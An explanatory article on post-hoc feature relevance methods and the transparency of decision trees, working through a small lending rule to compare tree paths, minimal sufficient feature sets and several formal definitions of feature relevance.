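# Feature relevance explanations for opaque classifiers, and how they relate to transparent models such as decision trees

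## Classifiers, features and the example used throughout

A classifier is a function, usually learned from data, that assigns an input to one of several classes. A credit model, for example, sorts loan applicants into those to approve and those to decline. The facts that go into the classifier, such as an applicant's income, are its features. Some classifiers are simple enough for a person to read like a set of instructions. Many of those in use are not, including models for credit scoring and medical diagnosis, which Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count among the current applications of machine learning. For classifiers that nobody can read, researchers have developed methods that score each feature by how much it matters and rank the features by score. It is an open question how much a person can learn from such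 a ranking about how the classifier gets from features to class.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) define a model with features numbered 1 to m. Feature i takes its values from a domain Dᵢ, which may hold categories, whole numbers or real numbers. The feature space D₁ × … × Dₘ is the set of all possible combinations of feature values. The model computes a function π from the feature space to a set V of outputs, which is finite for a classifier. The function must also not be constant, which is sensible because a classifier that gave every input the same output would leave nothing to explain. The definition doesn't specify how the function is represented, and Létoffé and colleagues show one function both as a table of all its inputs and as a tree.

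Developers produce most classifiers by training. A developer collects examples whose class is already known, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid, chooses a family of functions, and runs an algorithm that searches the family for a function that makes few mistakes on the examples. A classifier's error is the share of cases it puts in the wrong class. Error on the training examples can be misleadingly low, because a flexible model may fit chance patterns in them as well as general ones (overfitting), so developers also measure error on examples they held back. The developer controls the training procedure but not its result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about neural networks, saying that people specify how the networks learn but not what they learn.

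### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree is a classifier in the form of a hierarchy of conditions. In *Decision trees*, a unit of Google's online course, each leaf holds a prediction and every other node holds a condition. Classification starts at the root, the top node. In the unit's example, which sorts animals, the root condition is "at least three legs", and the next node on the yes side has the condition "at least three eyes". An animal with four legs and two eyes meets the first condition, fails the second and ends at the leaf for dogs. The nodes along the way are called its inference path.

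The example used from here on is a small lending rule. The lender first checks whether the applicant is salaried (S). If so, the lender approves when income is above a fixed bar (I) and otherwise declines. If the applicant is not salaried, income plays no part, and the lender approves when there is a guarantor (G), someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not. The name "routing rule" suits it, because the answer about salary routes the applicant to one test or the other. As a formula, the lender approves when (S and I) or (not S and G). As a tree, the rule has three conditions and four leaves:

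```
Salaried (S)?
├── yes: Income above the bar (I)?
│        ├── yes: approve
│        └── no:  decline
└── no:  Guarantor (G)?
         ├── yes: approve
         └── no:  decline
```

A salaried applicant with income above the threshold and no guarantor follows the path from S to I to "approve". The condition on G lies on another branch, so a guarantor would have made no difference to this applicant. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) treats the path from root to leaf as the explanation of a tree's prediction. That explanation seems sufficient for a tree of this size, which has only four such paths.

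A person wrote the routing rule, but an algorithm such as CART, described in *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), usually builds the trees used in machine learning. CART tries each candidate condition at the root and keeps the one that splits the examples into the two groups least mixed in class. It then repeats the search within each group, stopping when, for example, a group contains a single class or another split would leave too few examples on one side.

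### Why forests and neural networks resist reading

Single trees tend to overfit. A tree ensemble reduces this problem by combining the predictions of many trees, and the random forest is the most popular kind. Google's *Random forests* describes the method. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the examples, drawn with repeats, which typically includes about two thirds of them. At each node the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features; for classification, many implementations default to the square root of the number of features. The algorithm does not prune the trees, which would mean cutting back branches that help little. The forest classifies a new case by a majority vote of its trees. In Google's example, accuracy on test data climbs quickly as the forest gains trees and levels off at around 0.865.

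A reader can still trace a path through any tree in the forest, but that path no longer determines the prediction, because the other trees may outvote that tree. A single tree can't replace the forest either. Google plots the first three trees of a forest on a simple two-dimensional problem, and each predicts worse than an ordinary pruned tree would. The forest as a whole predicts well because its trees make largely different mistakes.

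Three trees might be manageable, and Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, accept that a small ensemble could still count as transparent. Forests in practice are much bigger. One forest, trained on census records with 14 features, has 3,000 trees and about 1.9 million conditions, according to node counts published by Google. If those trees were balanced, a single person's record would pass through about nine conditions in each, or roughly 28,000 in total. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) likewise says that realistic forests consist of many deep trees, so people struggle to follow the paths behind even one prediction.

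A neural network has layers of nodes instead of such a path. Each node multiplies each output of the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function; the final layer gives the class. A network of three nodes can implement the routing rule if 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, and each node outputs 1 when its sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The first node computes S + I with threshold 1.5, so it outputs 1 only for salaried applicants with income above the bar. The second computes G − S with threshold 0.5, so it outputs 1 only for applicants who have a guarantor and no salary. The last node adds these two outputs, again with threshold 0.5, and a 1 means "approve". The network agrees with the tree on every applicant, but it contains no explicit instruction to check salary first. S has weight +1 in one sum and −1 in the other, and a reader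 has to work out the combined effect of those weights.

With three nodes, that takes a minute. Belle and Papantonis accept that a very simple network could be readable, but say that such networks are of little practical interest. According to Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* (2025), a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, which a person has no chance of following. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the computation from a network's internals. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues describe these methods as promising, but warn that the recovered circuits may capture only part of what the model computes.

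### Two routes to understanding a classifier

Someone who needs to understand a classifier can build one that people can read, or can train whatever predicts best and explain it afterwards. A transparent model is one that a person can understand from its own structure. The usual examples are short decision trees and rule lists. An opaque model has a structure that is too complex to follow or is hidden, as when a company lets outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but keeps the model private. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate procedure produces after training. Vidal and Ferry note that such an explanation may need only the ability to query the model, and that it can mislead, vary from one run to the next or be open to manipulation. The border between transparent and opaque is not sharp, and surveys distinguish three levels of transparency. By convention, single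 trees and linear models count as transparent, and random forests and deep networks as opaque.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sort post-hoc explanations into six families: text explanations, visualisations, local explanations, explanations by example, explanations by simplification and feature relevance explanations. They define feature relevance methods as those that clarify a model's "inner functioning" by giving a relevance score to each variable, or feature, that the model handles. The scores measure how sensitive the model's output is to each feature, and comparing them shows how important each feature is to that output. The procedures range from shuffling a feature's values to averaging its contribution over many combinations of features. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that one can regard feature relevance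 as "an indirect method to explain a model".

The word "indirect" matters in this definition because a relevance score, unlike the conditions of a tree or the weights of a network, is not part of the model. It is a measurement, typically of how the output or the error responds to changes in the input. The model's inner functioning has to be inferred from that measurement, and how far this is possible is less clear than the definition suggests. Belle and Papantonis call the scores a first step, and not always a complete explanation. Mairhöfer and colleagues place variable importance among the methods that describe selected aspects of a model without supplying a readable model to predict with. Barez and colleagues go further and argue that such methods identify which inputs matter, but not the computations that link inputs to outputs. That is difficult to reconcile with "inner functioning",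 unless "indirect" is read very loosely.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call one of their six families "local explanations", but the distinction applies to the other families too, and relevance scores can be local or global. In the routing rule, the path "salaried, income above the bar, approve" is a local explanation, and the full tree is a global one. The path fully explains the decision for that applicant but doesn't cover anyone without a salary. The gap between local and global explanations is wider for scores, because global methods, according to *Methods Overview*, describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. A guarantor makes no difference for salaried applicants but determines the outcome for everyone else, and a single global score for G has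 to cover both groups.

### The routing rule and the voting rule

Post-hoc methods can also be applied to transparent models. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, points out that one can compute permutation importance, a common relevance score, for a decision tree. When a classifier's workings are in plain view, one can check the feature scores against them, which one cannot do with a forest of 3,000 trees. The routing rule is small enough for a reader to compute the scores and check them by hand.

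Many relevance scores depend on the population of applicants as well as on the rule, so the example needs a population. In this population, S, I and G are independent and each is true for half of the applicants, so each of the eight possible combinations has probability 1/8. Real features would be correlated, since people with a salary are more likely to meet an income threshold. But assuming independence keeps the arithmetic short and prevents one feature from acting as a proxy for another. Since there are no repayment records, the rule's own outputs count as the correct answers, and its error is zero.

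Comparison with a voting rule helps to separate the effect of the features on a score from the effect of the rule. It uses the same three features and approves when at least two of them hold. Its formula is (S and I) or (S and G) or (I and G). In the table, 1 means that the feature holds and 0 that it does not.

| S (salaried) | I (income above the bar) | G (guarantor) | Routing rule | Voting rule |
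|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | decline | decline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **approve** | **decline** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | decline | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | decline | decline |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | **decline** | **approve** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve |

Both rules approve applicants in four of the eight rows, so their approval rates are identical. They disagree on the two rows in bold, a quarter of all applicants. One is the applicant whose only asset is a guarantor. The routing rule approves this applicant because anyone without a salary needs only a guarantor, while the voting rule rejects the applicant because a guarantor is only one vote out of three. The other applicant has a salary and a guarantor but an income below the bar. The voting rule approves this applicant with two votes, whereas the routing rule rejects the applicant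 because it considers only income for people with a salary.

Those two rows reflect a difference in how the rules work. In the voting rule, the three features are interchangeable, so swapping any two columns leaves the outputs unchanged. Gaining a feature can also never hurt an applicant. In the routing rule, S selects which of the other two features decides the outcome, so a salary can help or harm. Becoming salaried changes the decision from "decline" to "approve" for an applicant with only a high income, but from "approve" to "decline" for one with only a guarantor. The voting rule also needs a larger tree, with at least six leaves, because whichever feature is at the root, both of the others can still affect the outcome on either branch.

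## What makes a model transparent, and how far decision trees qualify

Anyone can read the four-leaf tree for the routing rule in a few seconds. But by convention, much larger single trees also count as transparent, and the convention doesn't specify what a reader should be able to do with a tree. Predicting a tree's output is a different skill from giving the reason for a particular decision.

### Three levels of transparency

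Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, divide transparency into three levels. The most demanding is simulatability, which requires that a person can work through the model unaided and think about it as a whole. This depends heavily on complexity, so a neural network with a single node qualifies but a long list of simple rules does not. Decomposability requires that a person can explain each of the model's inputs, parameters and calculations, so the inputs themselves must make sense to the reader. Algorithmic transparency, the weakest level, requires that the user can understand how the model gets from input to output, and that people can explore the model fully through mathematical analysis. Every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

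The weakest level of transparency is also the least clear, because its definition concerns how a finished model computes but its example concerns training. In the example, a linear model qualifies because people can understand its error surface, which is how its error changes with its parameters. A deep network fails because nobody can observe its full error surface and training only approximates a solution.

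The table applies the three levels to four models.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing rule as a four-leaf tree | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree with 500 leaves | only one path at a time | yes | yes |
| Four-leaf tree over unreadable features | only mechanically | no | yes |
| Random forest | no | no | disputable |

A decision tree with 499 yes-or-no conditions has 500 leaves. If the tree is balanced, it tests each applicant on about nine of those conditions, because nine yes-or-no answers distinguish 512 cases. A patient reader can predict its output for one applicant. Describing in general which applicants the tree declines would require keeping hundreds of paths in mind. For this reason, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that a simulatable tree becomes merely decomposable as it grows. The number of leaves is only a rough guide to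 path length, since trees can be very lopsided. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) report a tree trained on thyroid data that has 222 nodes but a depth of 48.

Even a small tree can be opaque if its features are hard to understand. Suppose the lender replaced S, I and G with three computed quantities, each a weighted sum of 200 account variables. The tree would keep its shape, and a clerk could still compare each number with its threshold and reach the correct leaf, but would have no idea what any of the conditions meant. On a literal reading of the definitions, this tree is simulatable but not decomposable, even though simulatable models are supposed to be a subset of decomposable ones. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this contradiction by requiring a simulatable tree to have features whose meaning is easy to understand.

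They also judge that combining trees into an ensemble destroys all three kinds of transparency. For a forest of 3,000 trees, the first two judgments are hard to dispute. The third depends on how one reads the definition. The procedure behind a forest, random samples followed by a majority vote, takes a few sentences to describe, and every step can be inspected. But nobody can work out from that description how a particular forest treats a particular kind of applicant, which a full mathematical exploration would have to show.

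Transparency depends on the reader and the presentation as well as the model, so every entry in the table also rests on an assumption about the reader. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, and they accept that a logistic regression, a standard transparent model, may need charts before non-experts can follow it. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when shown results as probabilities, and in 46% when shown the same results as natural frequencies, such as "3 out of 100".

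### One function, two trees

The lender wrote the routing rule with the salary condition at the top. A training algorithm such as CART, given only the lender's decisions, would build a different tree, because it chooses each split without considering later ones. Among the eight equally likely applicants, used here as the training examples, the rule approves two of the four with a salary and two of the four without. Splitting on S therefore leaves both groups as mixed as the whole and gains nothing. Splitting on I is better, because the rule approves three of the four applicants above the income bar and only one of the four below it. Splitting on G is exactly as good as splitting on I, so CART starts with one or the other.

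Suppose that it starts with I. Among the four applicants above the bar, a split on S gives one pure group, since the rule approves both salaried applicants, and one mixed pair. The same happens below the bar, where the rule declines both salaried applicants. Only G can separate the mixed pairs that remain. The result has six leaves:

```
Income above the bar (I)?
├── yes: Salaried (S)?
│        ├── yes: approve
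│        └── no:  Guarantor (G)?
│                 ├── yes: approve
│                 └── no:  decline
└── no:  Salaried (S)?
         ├── yes: decline
         └── no:  Guarantor (G)?
                  ├── yes: approve
                  └── no:  decline
```

G and S also tied at the second step, but every way of breaking the ties leads to six leaves. The tree agrees with the routing rule on all eight applicants, but it needs five conditions where the lender's tree needs three. It also makes it harder to see that income plays no part for people without a salary, because a reader has to compare the two "no" branches under S and notice that they are identical. Although the two trees represent the same function, relevance scores based on how much each condition separates the classes differ between them.

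Both trees are fully simulatable, and both describe a correct way of computing the decision. Reading a tree shows how it reaches its output, but does not by itself show whether every step was necessary.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Logic provides an exact way to say which features a prediction needed. Let π be the classifier's function, let v = (v₁, …, vₘ) be the case to explain, and let c = π(v) be its predicted class. A set X of features is sufficient for the prediction if

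for every x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then π(x) = c.

In words, fixing the features in X at their actual values guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Researchers in formal explainability call such a set an abductive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the definition to models with numerical outputs by counting an output as unchanged if it stays within a chosen tolerance of the original.

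A sufficient set of features is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, so one minimal set can be larger than another. Izza and colleagues analyse a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read a message in an online discussion, based on the message's length, whether it starts a new thread, and whether the reader knows the author. The tree predicts that the person skips every long message and every follow-up by an unknown author. For a long follow-up by an unknown author, length alone is therefore a minimal sufficient set. The pair of thread and author is also minimal, because neither feature is sufficient without the other.

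For the routing rule, three combinations guarantee approval: a salary with income above the bar, no salary with a guarantor, and income above the bar with a guarantor. The last one is sufficient because the applicant passes whichever test the salary condition selects. No single feature is enough. For example, income above the bar leads to approval in only three of the four possible cases.

We can compare these combinations with the paths of the trees. In the lender's four-leaf tree, every path has two conditions, and both are necessary. In the six-leaf tree, the two paths for salaried applicants also have two necessary conditions, but each of the four longer paths has one unnecessary condition.

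| Path in the six-leaf tree | Prediction | Minimal sufficient sets on the path |
|---|---|---|
| high income, no salary, guarantor | approve | no salary + guarantor; or high income + guarantor |
| high income, no salary, no guarantor | decline | no salary + no guarantor |
| low income, no salary, guarantor | approve | no salary + guarantor |
| low income, no salary, no guarantor | decline | no salary + no guarantor; or low income + no guarantor |

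Half of all applicants end up on one of these four paths. Someone who reads the path as the reason for a decision would tell an applicant without a salary or a guarantor that low income contributed to the refusal, even though a higher income would not have changed the decision.

Even the four-leaf tree does not show every minimal sufficient set. An applicant with a salary, a high income and a guarantor follows the path "salaried, income above the bar". A high income and a guarantor would also have been enough for approval, but no path in that tree contains this pair. Izza and colleagues concentrate on sets drawn from the path a case follows, and their measurements of redundancy cover only those sets.

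### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues call a path in a decision tree redundant if it tests at least one feature that is not needed for the prediction. They prove that for some functions no tree can avoid such paths. One example is a rule that approves an applicant if at least one of m conditions holds. Whichever condition a tree tests first, a "yes" approves the applicant and a "no" leaves the same problem with m − 1 conditions. The tree therefore has a path with m − 1 answers of "no" followed by a "yes". That last answer is enough to justify the approval, so the path is m times as long as the reason for the prediction. The proof applies to every tree that classifies all inputs correctly, including the smallest, so a better training algorithm would not remove the redundancy.

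Decision trees for the voting rule also contain redundancy. Two features that agree settle a majority of three, so any path that tests all three includes an unnecessary feature. Every tree for this rule has such a path, because the rule requires at least six leaves and a tree that tests at most two features per path has at most four. The redundancy in the routing rule's six-leaf tree, by contrast, results from greedy training.

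A tree has no redundant paths exactly when the conditions on each path form a minimal sufficient combination for the class at the path's leaf. This result nearly restates the definition. Izza and colleagues make the stronger claim that few functions have such trees, so training will rarely produce one. They support this claim with an argument about how restricted the corresponding formulas are, and with experiments.

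The experiments used 67 public datasets and two programs that learn trees. Interpretable AI, a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, was limited to a depth of six. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), an older program, was run with pruning. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant, and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees. The redundant paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of the feature space respectively. These feature-space percentages count possible inputs, many of which may never occur, so they do not measure how many real people would receive a redundant explanation.

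In deep trees, a path can be much longer than a sufficient reason. In the thyroid tree of depth 48, one path has 40 conditions, while its minimal sufficient sets contain five or six features. Part of this difference is harmless, because ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path.

Redundancy also occurs in trees that authors chose for their clarity. Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and all of them have redundant paths, which make up 11% to 80% of the paths in each tree. They selected the examples themselves, so the list can't be used to estimate a general rate. Several of these trees have only three leaves, so even very small trees can have redundant paths. In a tree for "A or B", for example, the answer about A is superfluous on the path "not A, B" because B alone makes the result true.

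Redundant paths also occur in trees built by algorithms that search for a provably optimal sparse tree, meaning one with the best balance between accuracy and size. In the trees of this type that Izza and colleagues examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One tree, which classifies positions in noughts and crosses, has eight paths, six of them redundant. One of its longest paths tests five squares of the board, although the contents of two are enough to guarantee the prediction. The optimisation minimises the size of the whole tree, which does not ensure that every condition on a path is necessary.

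### What follows for the transparency of trees

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not regard decision trees as interpretable if interpretability means that explanations are succinct. Their conclusion depends largely on that definition. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) concedes that a path with superfluous conditions is still correct. But he argues that a superfluous condition may draw a decision-maker's attention to a feature that made no difference, and that it takes up some of the few items people can keep in mind at once. A doctor reading a diagnostic path, for example, could waste time on an irrelevant symptom.

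One could argue that a redundant condition or two hardly matters in a small tree. Marques-Silva objects that anyone who tolerates redundancy would also have to accept a list of all the features as an explanation, and that large, deep trees are used in practice. The second objection is stronger. Someone can accept a little redundancy without accepting any amount of it, and a path with three conditions, one of them unnecessary, is still far more informative than a list of all the features.

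The dispute is easier to assess if we distinguish a model's mechanism, the procedure that turns feature values into an output, from the reason for an output, which is what guaranteed it. The mechanism includes the order of the model's conditions and their thresholds. In the six-leaf tree, the income condition at the root is part of the mechanism for every applicant, because the tree tests it first. It is not part of the reason for refusing an applicant with no salary and no guarantor. A path therefore describes the mechanism accurately but may include conditions that are not part of the reason. The results of Izza and colleagues undermine the habit of treating a path as both, but not the claim that a person can follow what a small tree does.

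A tree also makes the shorter reason cheap to find. Take the path "high income, no salary, guarantor", which ends in approval. Three paths in the six-leaf tree end in "decline", and a sufficient set has to rule out all of them:

- "High income, no salary, no guarantor" differs from the applicant's path only in G, so the set must contain G.
- "Low income, salaried" differs in I and S, so the set must contain at least one of them.
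- "Low income, no salary, no guarantor" differs in I and G, and G already rules it out.

The minimal sufficient sets are therefore G with I and G with S, as in the table above. Izza and colleagues give algorithms that find one such set in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the tree. One of them starts with all the features on the path and lets each one vary in turn. If the tree could then reach another class, the algorithm keeps that feature; otherwise it drops it. For the Interpretable AI trees, removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds to train one. Finding a set with the fewest possible features is much harder (NP-hard), so the fast methods guarantee only that no feature in the set is superfluous.

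This speed depends on access to a tree. Marques-Silva reported in 2023 that practical methods also existed for random forests, but that computing such sets for neural networks was still difficult at scale. The same work that questions the readability of trees also gives a reason to use them, because software can extract exact and concise explanations from their structure.

### How well people read small trees

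Researchers can partly test whether a model is simulatable by showing it to people and asking them to predict its output. *ReShap* (2026) includes such a test, in which 50 participants see a decision tree and situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man and must name the move the tree selects. Participants also rate their trust in the tree, but this doesn't measure simulatability, since a person may trust a model without being able to follow it.

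Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran a larger experiment with 340 people recruited online. They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features for each. One group of participants saw a decision tree with a depth of two or three. A second group saw the weights of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds the results, and a third saw a mixture of both. The tree and the linear model were surrogates, simpler models trained to imitate the network, and each matched the network's output on 90% of the cases shown. Each participant predicted the network's class for 40 cases, with the explanation visible for some and hidden for others.

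Participants who could see the tree predicted correctly in 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% for applying the tree without mistakes. People can evidently use a tree of this size, but they make errors. When they had to remember the tree, accuracy fell to 63.9% for both datasets. In a preliminary study with 24 students who thought aloud, some remembered the wrong threshold or forgot which feature came next. Participants did not do significantly worse with trees of depth three than with trees of depth two, but this is little evidence about how they would do with trees that have hundreds of leaves.

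Participants who saw linear weights, however, did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. In the wine cases, their accuracy from memory was 72.3%, compared with 63.9% for trees. The tree worked better for mushrooms, where participants with the weights in view reached only 65.6%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues review earlier comparisons of rules and weights, which also had mixed results. The better format seems to depend on the data, which would make sense if some relationships fit a sum and others fit a series of conditions.

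Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 of 640 people for failing a short comprehension test. The accuracy figures therefore describe readers who had already shown that they understood the display, and are probably too high for the general public.

In a second task, participants had to alter one feature so that the network's class would change, which proved harder than predicting the class. For wine, they succeeded in 26.8% of cases with trees and 43.6% with weights, while for mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. The task is more demanding because a reader has to follow a second path through the tree as well as the original one. Under the routing rule, for example, an applicant with a salary, a high income and a guarantor would still get approval after losing the salary, because the other branch also leads to approval. Many participants seem to have avoided this effort. Using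 a cognitive model fitted to the data, Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated that participants simply repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the attempts with trees.

The success rate may also have been low for a reason other than misreading. The network decided whether an attempt counted, and the tree's thresholds only approximated the points at which the network's output changed. A participant could read the tree perfectly, move a value just past the threshold and still fail. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found signs of this in their cognitive model, where larger changes succeeded more often. The experiment therefore measures how useful a tree is as a stand-in for a network, and it probably understates how well people could alter the output of a tree that makes the decisions itself.

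People may also want to correct a model's predictions, which requires them to judge when it is wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) studies this using forecasts of demand for rental bikes. The experiment separately varies whether participants see the model's structure and how far they may adjust its forecasts, which makes it possible to distinguish the effect of understanding a model from the effect of having control over it.

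When the deployed model is itself a tree, software can again compensate for readers' limits in finding changes that flip a decision. Izza and colleagues show that an algorithm can list, in polynomial time, every minimal set of features whose change could alter a prediction. For the applicant with a salary, a high income and a guarantor, the list contains two sets: income alone, and salary together with guarantor.

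## What it means for a feature to be relevant

Whether a feature counts as relevant depends on the definition of relevance. An applicant with a high income and a guarantor gets approval with or without a salary, so one could call salary irrelevant to the decision. But if the applicant has a salary, it belongs to one of the minimal sufficient sets for the approval, so one could also call it relevant. A relevance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it is based on.

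Defining relevance was a problem before today's opaque models. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) applies four definitions to one example with five yes-or-no features. The class is positive when X₁ and X₂ differ. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. Under one definition all five features are relevant, under another none are, and under the other two only X₁ is.

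Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort definitions of feature relevance by exactly what would make a feature irrelevant. The idea comes from statistics, where a test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what the absence of an effect would mean. They do not look for one correct definition, because people who ask whether a feature matters may be asking different questions.

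### Five kinds of irrelevance

Let π be the model's function, Xⱼ a feature, X₋ⱼ the other features, and Y the outcome. For the routing rule, the outcome is the lender's decision, which the model reproduces exactly.

A feature is functionally irrelevant if there is a function g such that

π(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every x in the feature space.

A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing only that feature never changes the model's output, regardless of the population. S is functionally relevant, because a salary can change the decision in either direction. Raskutti and colleagues also define a local version, in which a feature is irrelevant if small changes to it around one input leave the output the same. That version suits smooth functions better than classifiers with thresholds. If the lender recorded income in pounds, a small change would affect the decision only for applicants very close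 to the threshold, so income would be locally irrelevant for almost everyone.

A feature is marginally irrelevant if

P(Y | Xⱼ) = P(Y).

A feature is marginally irrelevant if knowing its value alone does not change the probability of the outcome. S is marginally irrelevant because the approval rate is 50% with or without a salary. I is marginally relevant because the approval rate is 75% above the threshold and 25% below it.

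Conditional irrelevance means that

P(Y | Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ) = P(Y | X₋ⱼ).

A feature is conditionally irrelevant if someone who already knows all the other features learns nothing more from it. S, which records whether an applicant has a salary, is conditionally relevant because among applicants with a high income and no guarantor, the approval rate is 50% overall, but 100% for those with a salary and 0% for those without.

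The risk-based definition concerns prediction errors. It fixes a family of models and a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions, and calls a feature irrelevant if

R*₋ⱼ = R*,

where R* is the lowest expected loss in the family with all the features and R*₋ⱼ the lowest without feature j. Suppose that the loss is the error rate and the family includes every possible rule. With all three features, the error is zero. Without S, the decision is still certain for applicants whose I and G agree, but it is a coin toss for the other half, so the lowest possible error is 25%. Removing I or G instead also gives 25%.

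Finally, a feature is causally irrelevant if

P(Y | do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = b)) for all values a and b.

The "do" means that somebody sets the feature to a value, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The approval rate would be 50% whether every applicant received a salary or every applicant lost it. By this definition S is causally irrelevant, although it determines the decision for half of all applicants. A salary would get a quarter of all applicants approved and another quarter rejected, but the formula compares only the totals. Raskutti and colleagues do not seem to apply the formula consistently. In their simulations they list the features of a parity rule as causally relevant, even though the effects cancel in the same way. If a feature counted as relevant whenever changing it would affect any individual, S would be relevant.

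These definitions suit different decisions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor needs marginal relevance to find out which of them are associated with a disease, and conditional relevance to find out whether the best possible prediction requires a particular biomarker. Ewald and colleagues add a version that conditions on a chosen group of features, which shows whether that group could replace the biomarker. They stress that each of these questions needs its own score.

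### Relevance to a single prediction

A sixth definition comes from logic and applies to one prediction at a time. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the applicant with a salary, a high income and a guarantor, all three features are relevant, because S and I form one such set and G and I form another. For an applicant with a salary and a high income but no guarantor, the only such set is S and I, so G is irrelevant. Across the eight possible applicants, S is relevant to every decision, and I and G are relevant to six each.

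A feature can be relevant in this sense even if changing it alone would not alter the prediction. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example with three features, any two of which are enough to guarantee the class. All three are relevant, but changing any one of them alone would not change the class.

A feature is functionally irrelevant exactly when it is logically irrelevant to every possible prediction. If the model's function does not depend on a feature, no minimal sufficient set contains it. If the function does depend on the feature, there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different classes, so every sufficient set for either input must include it.

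### When a feature has a copy

Suppose the lender's database contains the income answer twice. Column I comes from the application form, and column C is an exact copy. The model is still the routing rule, and it reads I.

| Meaning | S | I without the copy | I with the copy | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | relevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| Marginal | irrelevant | relevant | relevant | relevant |
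| Conditional | relevant | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Risk-based | relevant | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | irrelevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| Logical | all 8 decisions | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | none |

The copy doesn't change the model, which still gives a different answer when someone alters I. But I no longer adds any information, because C already contains it. A developer could drop I and train a new model on S, G and C without losing accuracy, though the old model would still need I as an input.

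Both income columns are conditionally irrelevant, yet dropping both would raise the lowest possible error from zero to 25%. John and colleagues introduced two degrees of relevance for such cases. A feature is strongly relevant if it is conditionally relevant given all the others, as S and G are here. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set of features. I and C are weakly relevant, since either one adds information to the set containing only S and G.

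Exact redundancy is common in practice. Developers often encode a category with four values as four yes-or-no features, and any three of these determine the fourth. John and colleagues point out that all four are then irrelevant under most definitions. An imperfect copy has a similar but weaker effect. If C differed from I for a random 1% of applicants, the best model without I would make mistakes only for salaried applicants with a wrong entry, who make up 0.5% of all applicants. Feature I would be conditionally relevant again, but its risk-based relevance would be 0.5 percentage points instead of 25.

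The functional and logical definitions also consider combinations that never occur, such as a high income in column I and a low one in column C. These combinations can matter even when one column is a perfect copy of the other, because a clerk may later mistype an entry. A mistake in column I may change the decision on the applicant, while the same mistake in column C would have no effect.

### The model, the best predictor and the world

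The copied feature shows that "Does income matter?" can be a question about a particular model or about the best prediction that anybody could make from the data. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call these extrinsic and intrinsic importance. They measure intrinsic importance by how much the expected loss of the best possible predictor rises without the feature. The extrinsic measure they study makes the same comparison between trained models. For squared error, the difference between the two measures has a simple form:

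extrinsic − intrinsic = (excess error of the model without the feature) − (excess error of the full model).

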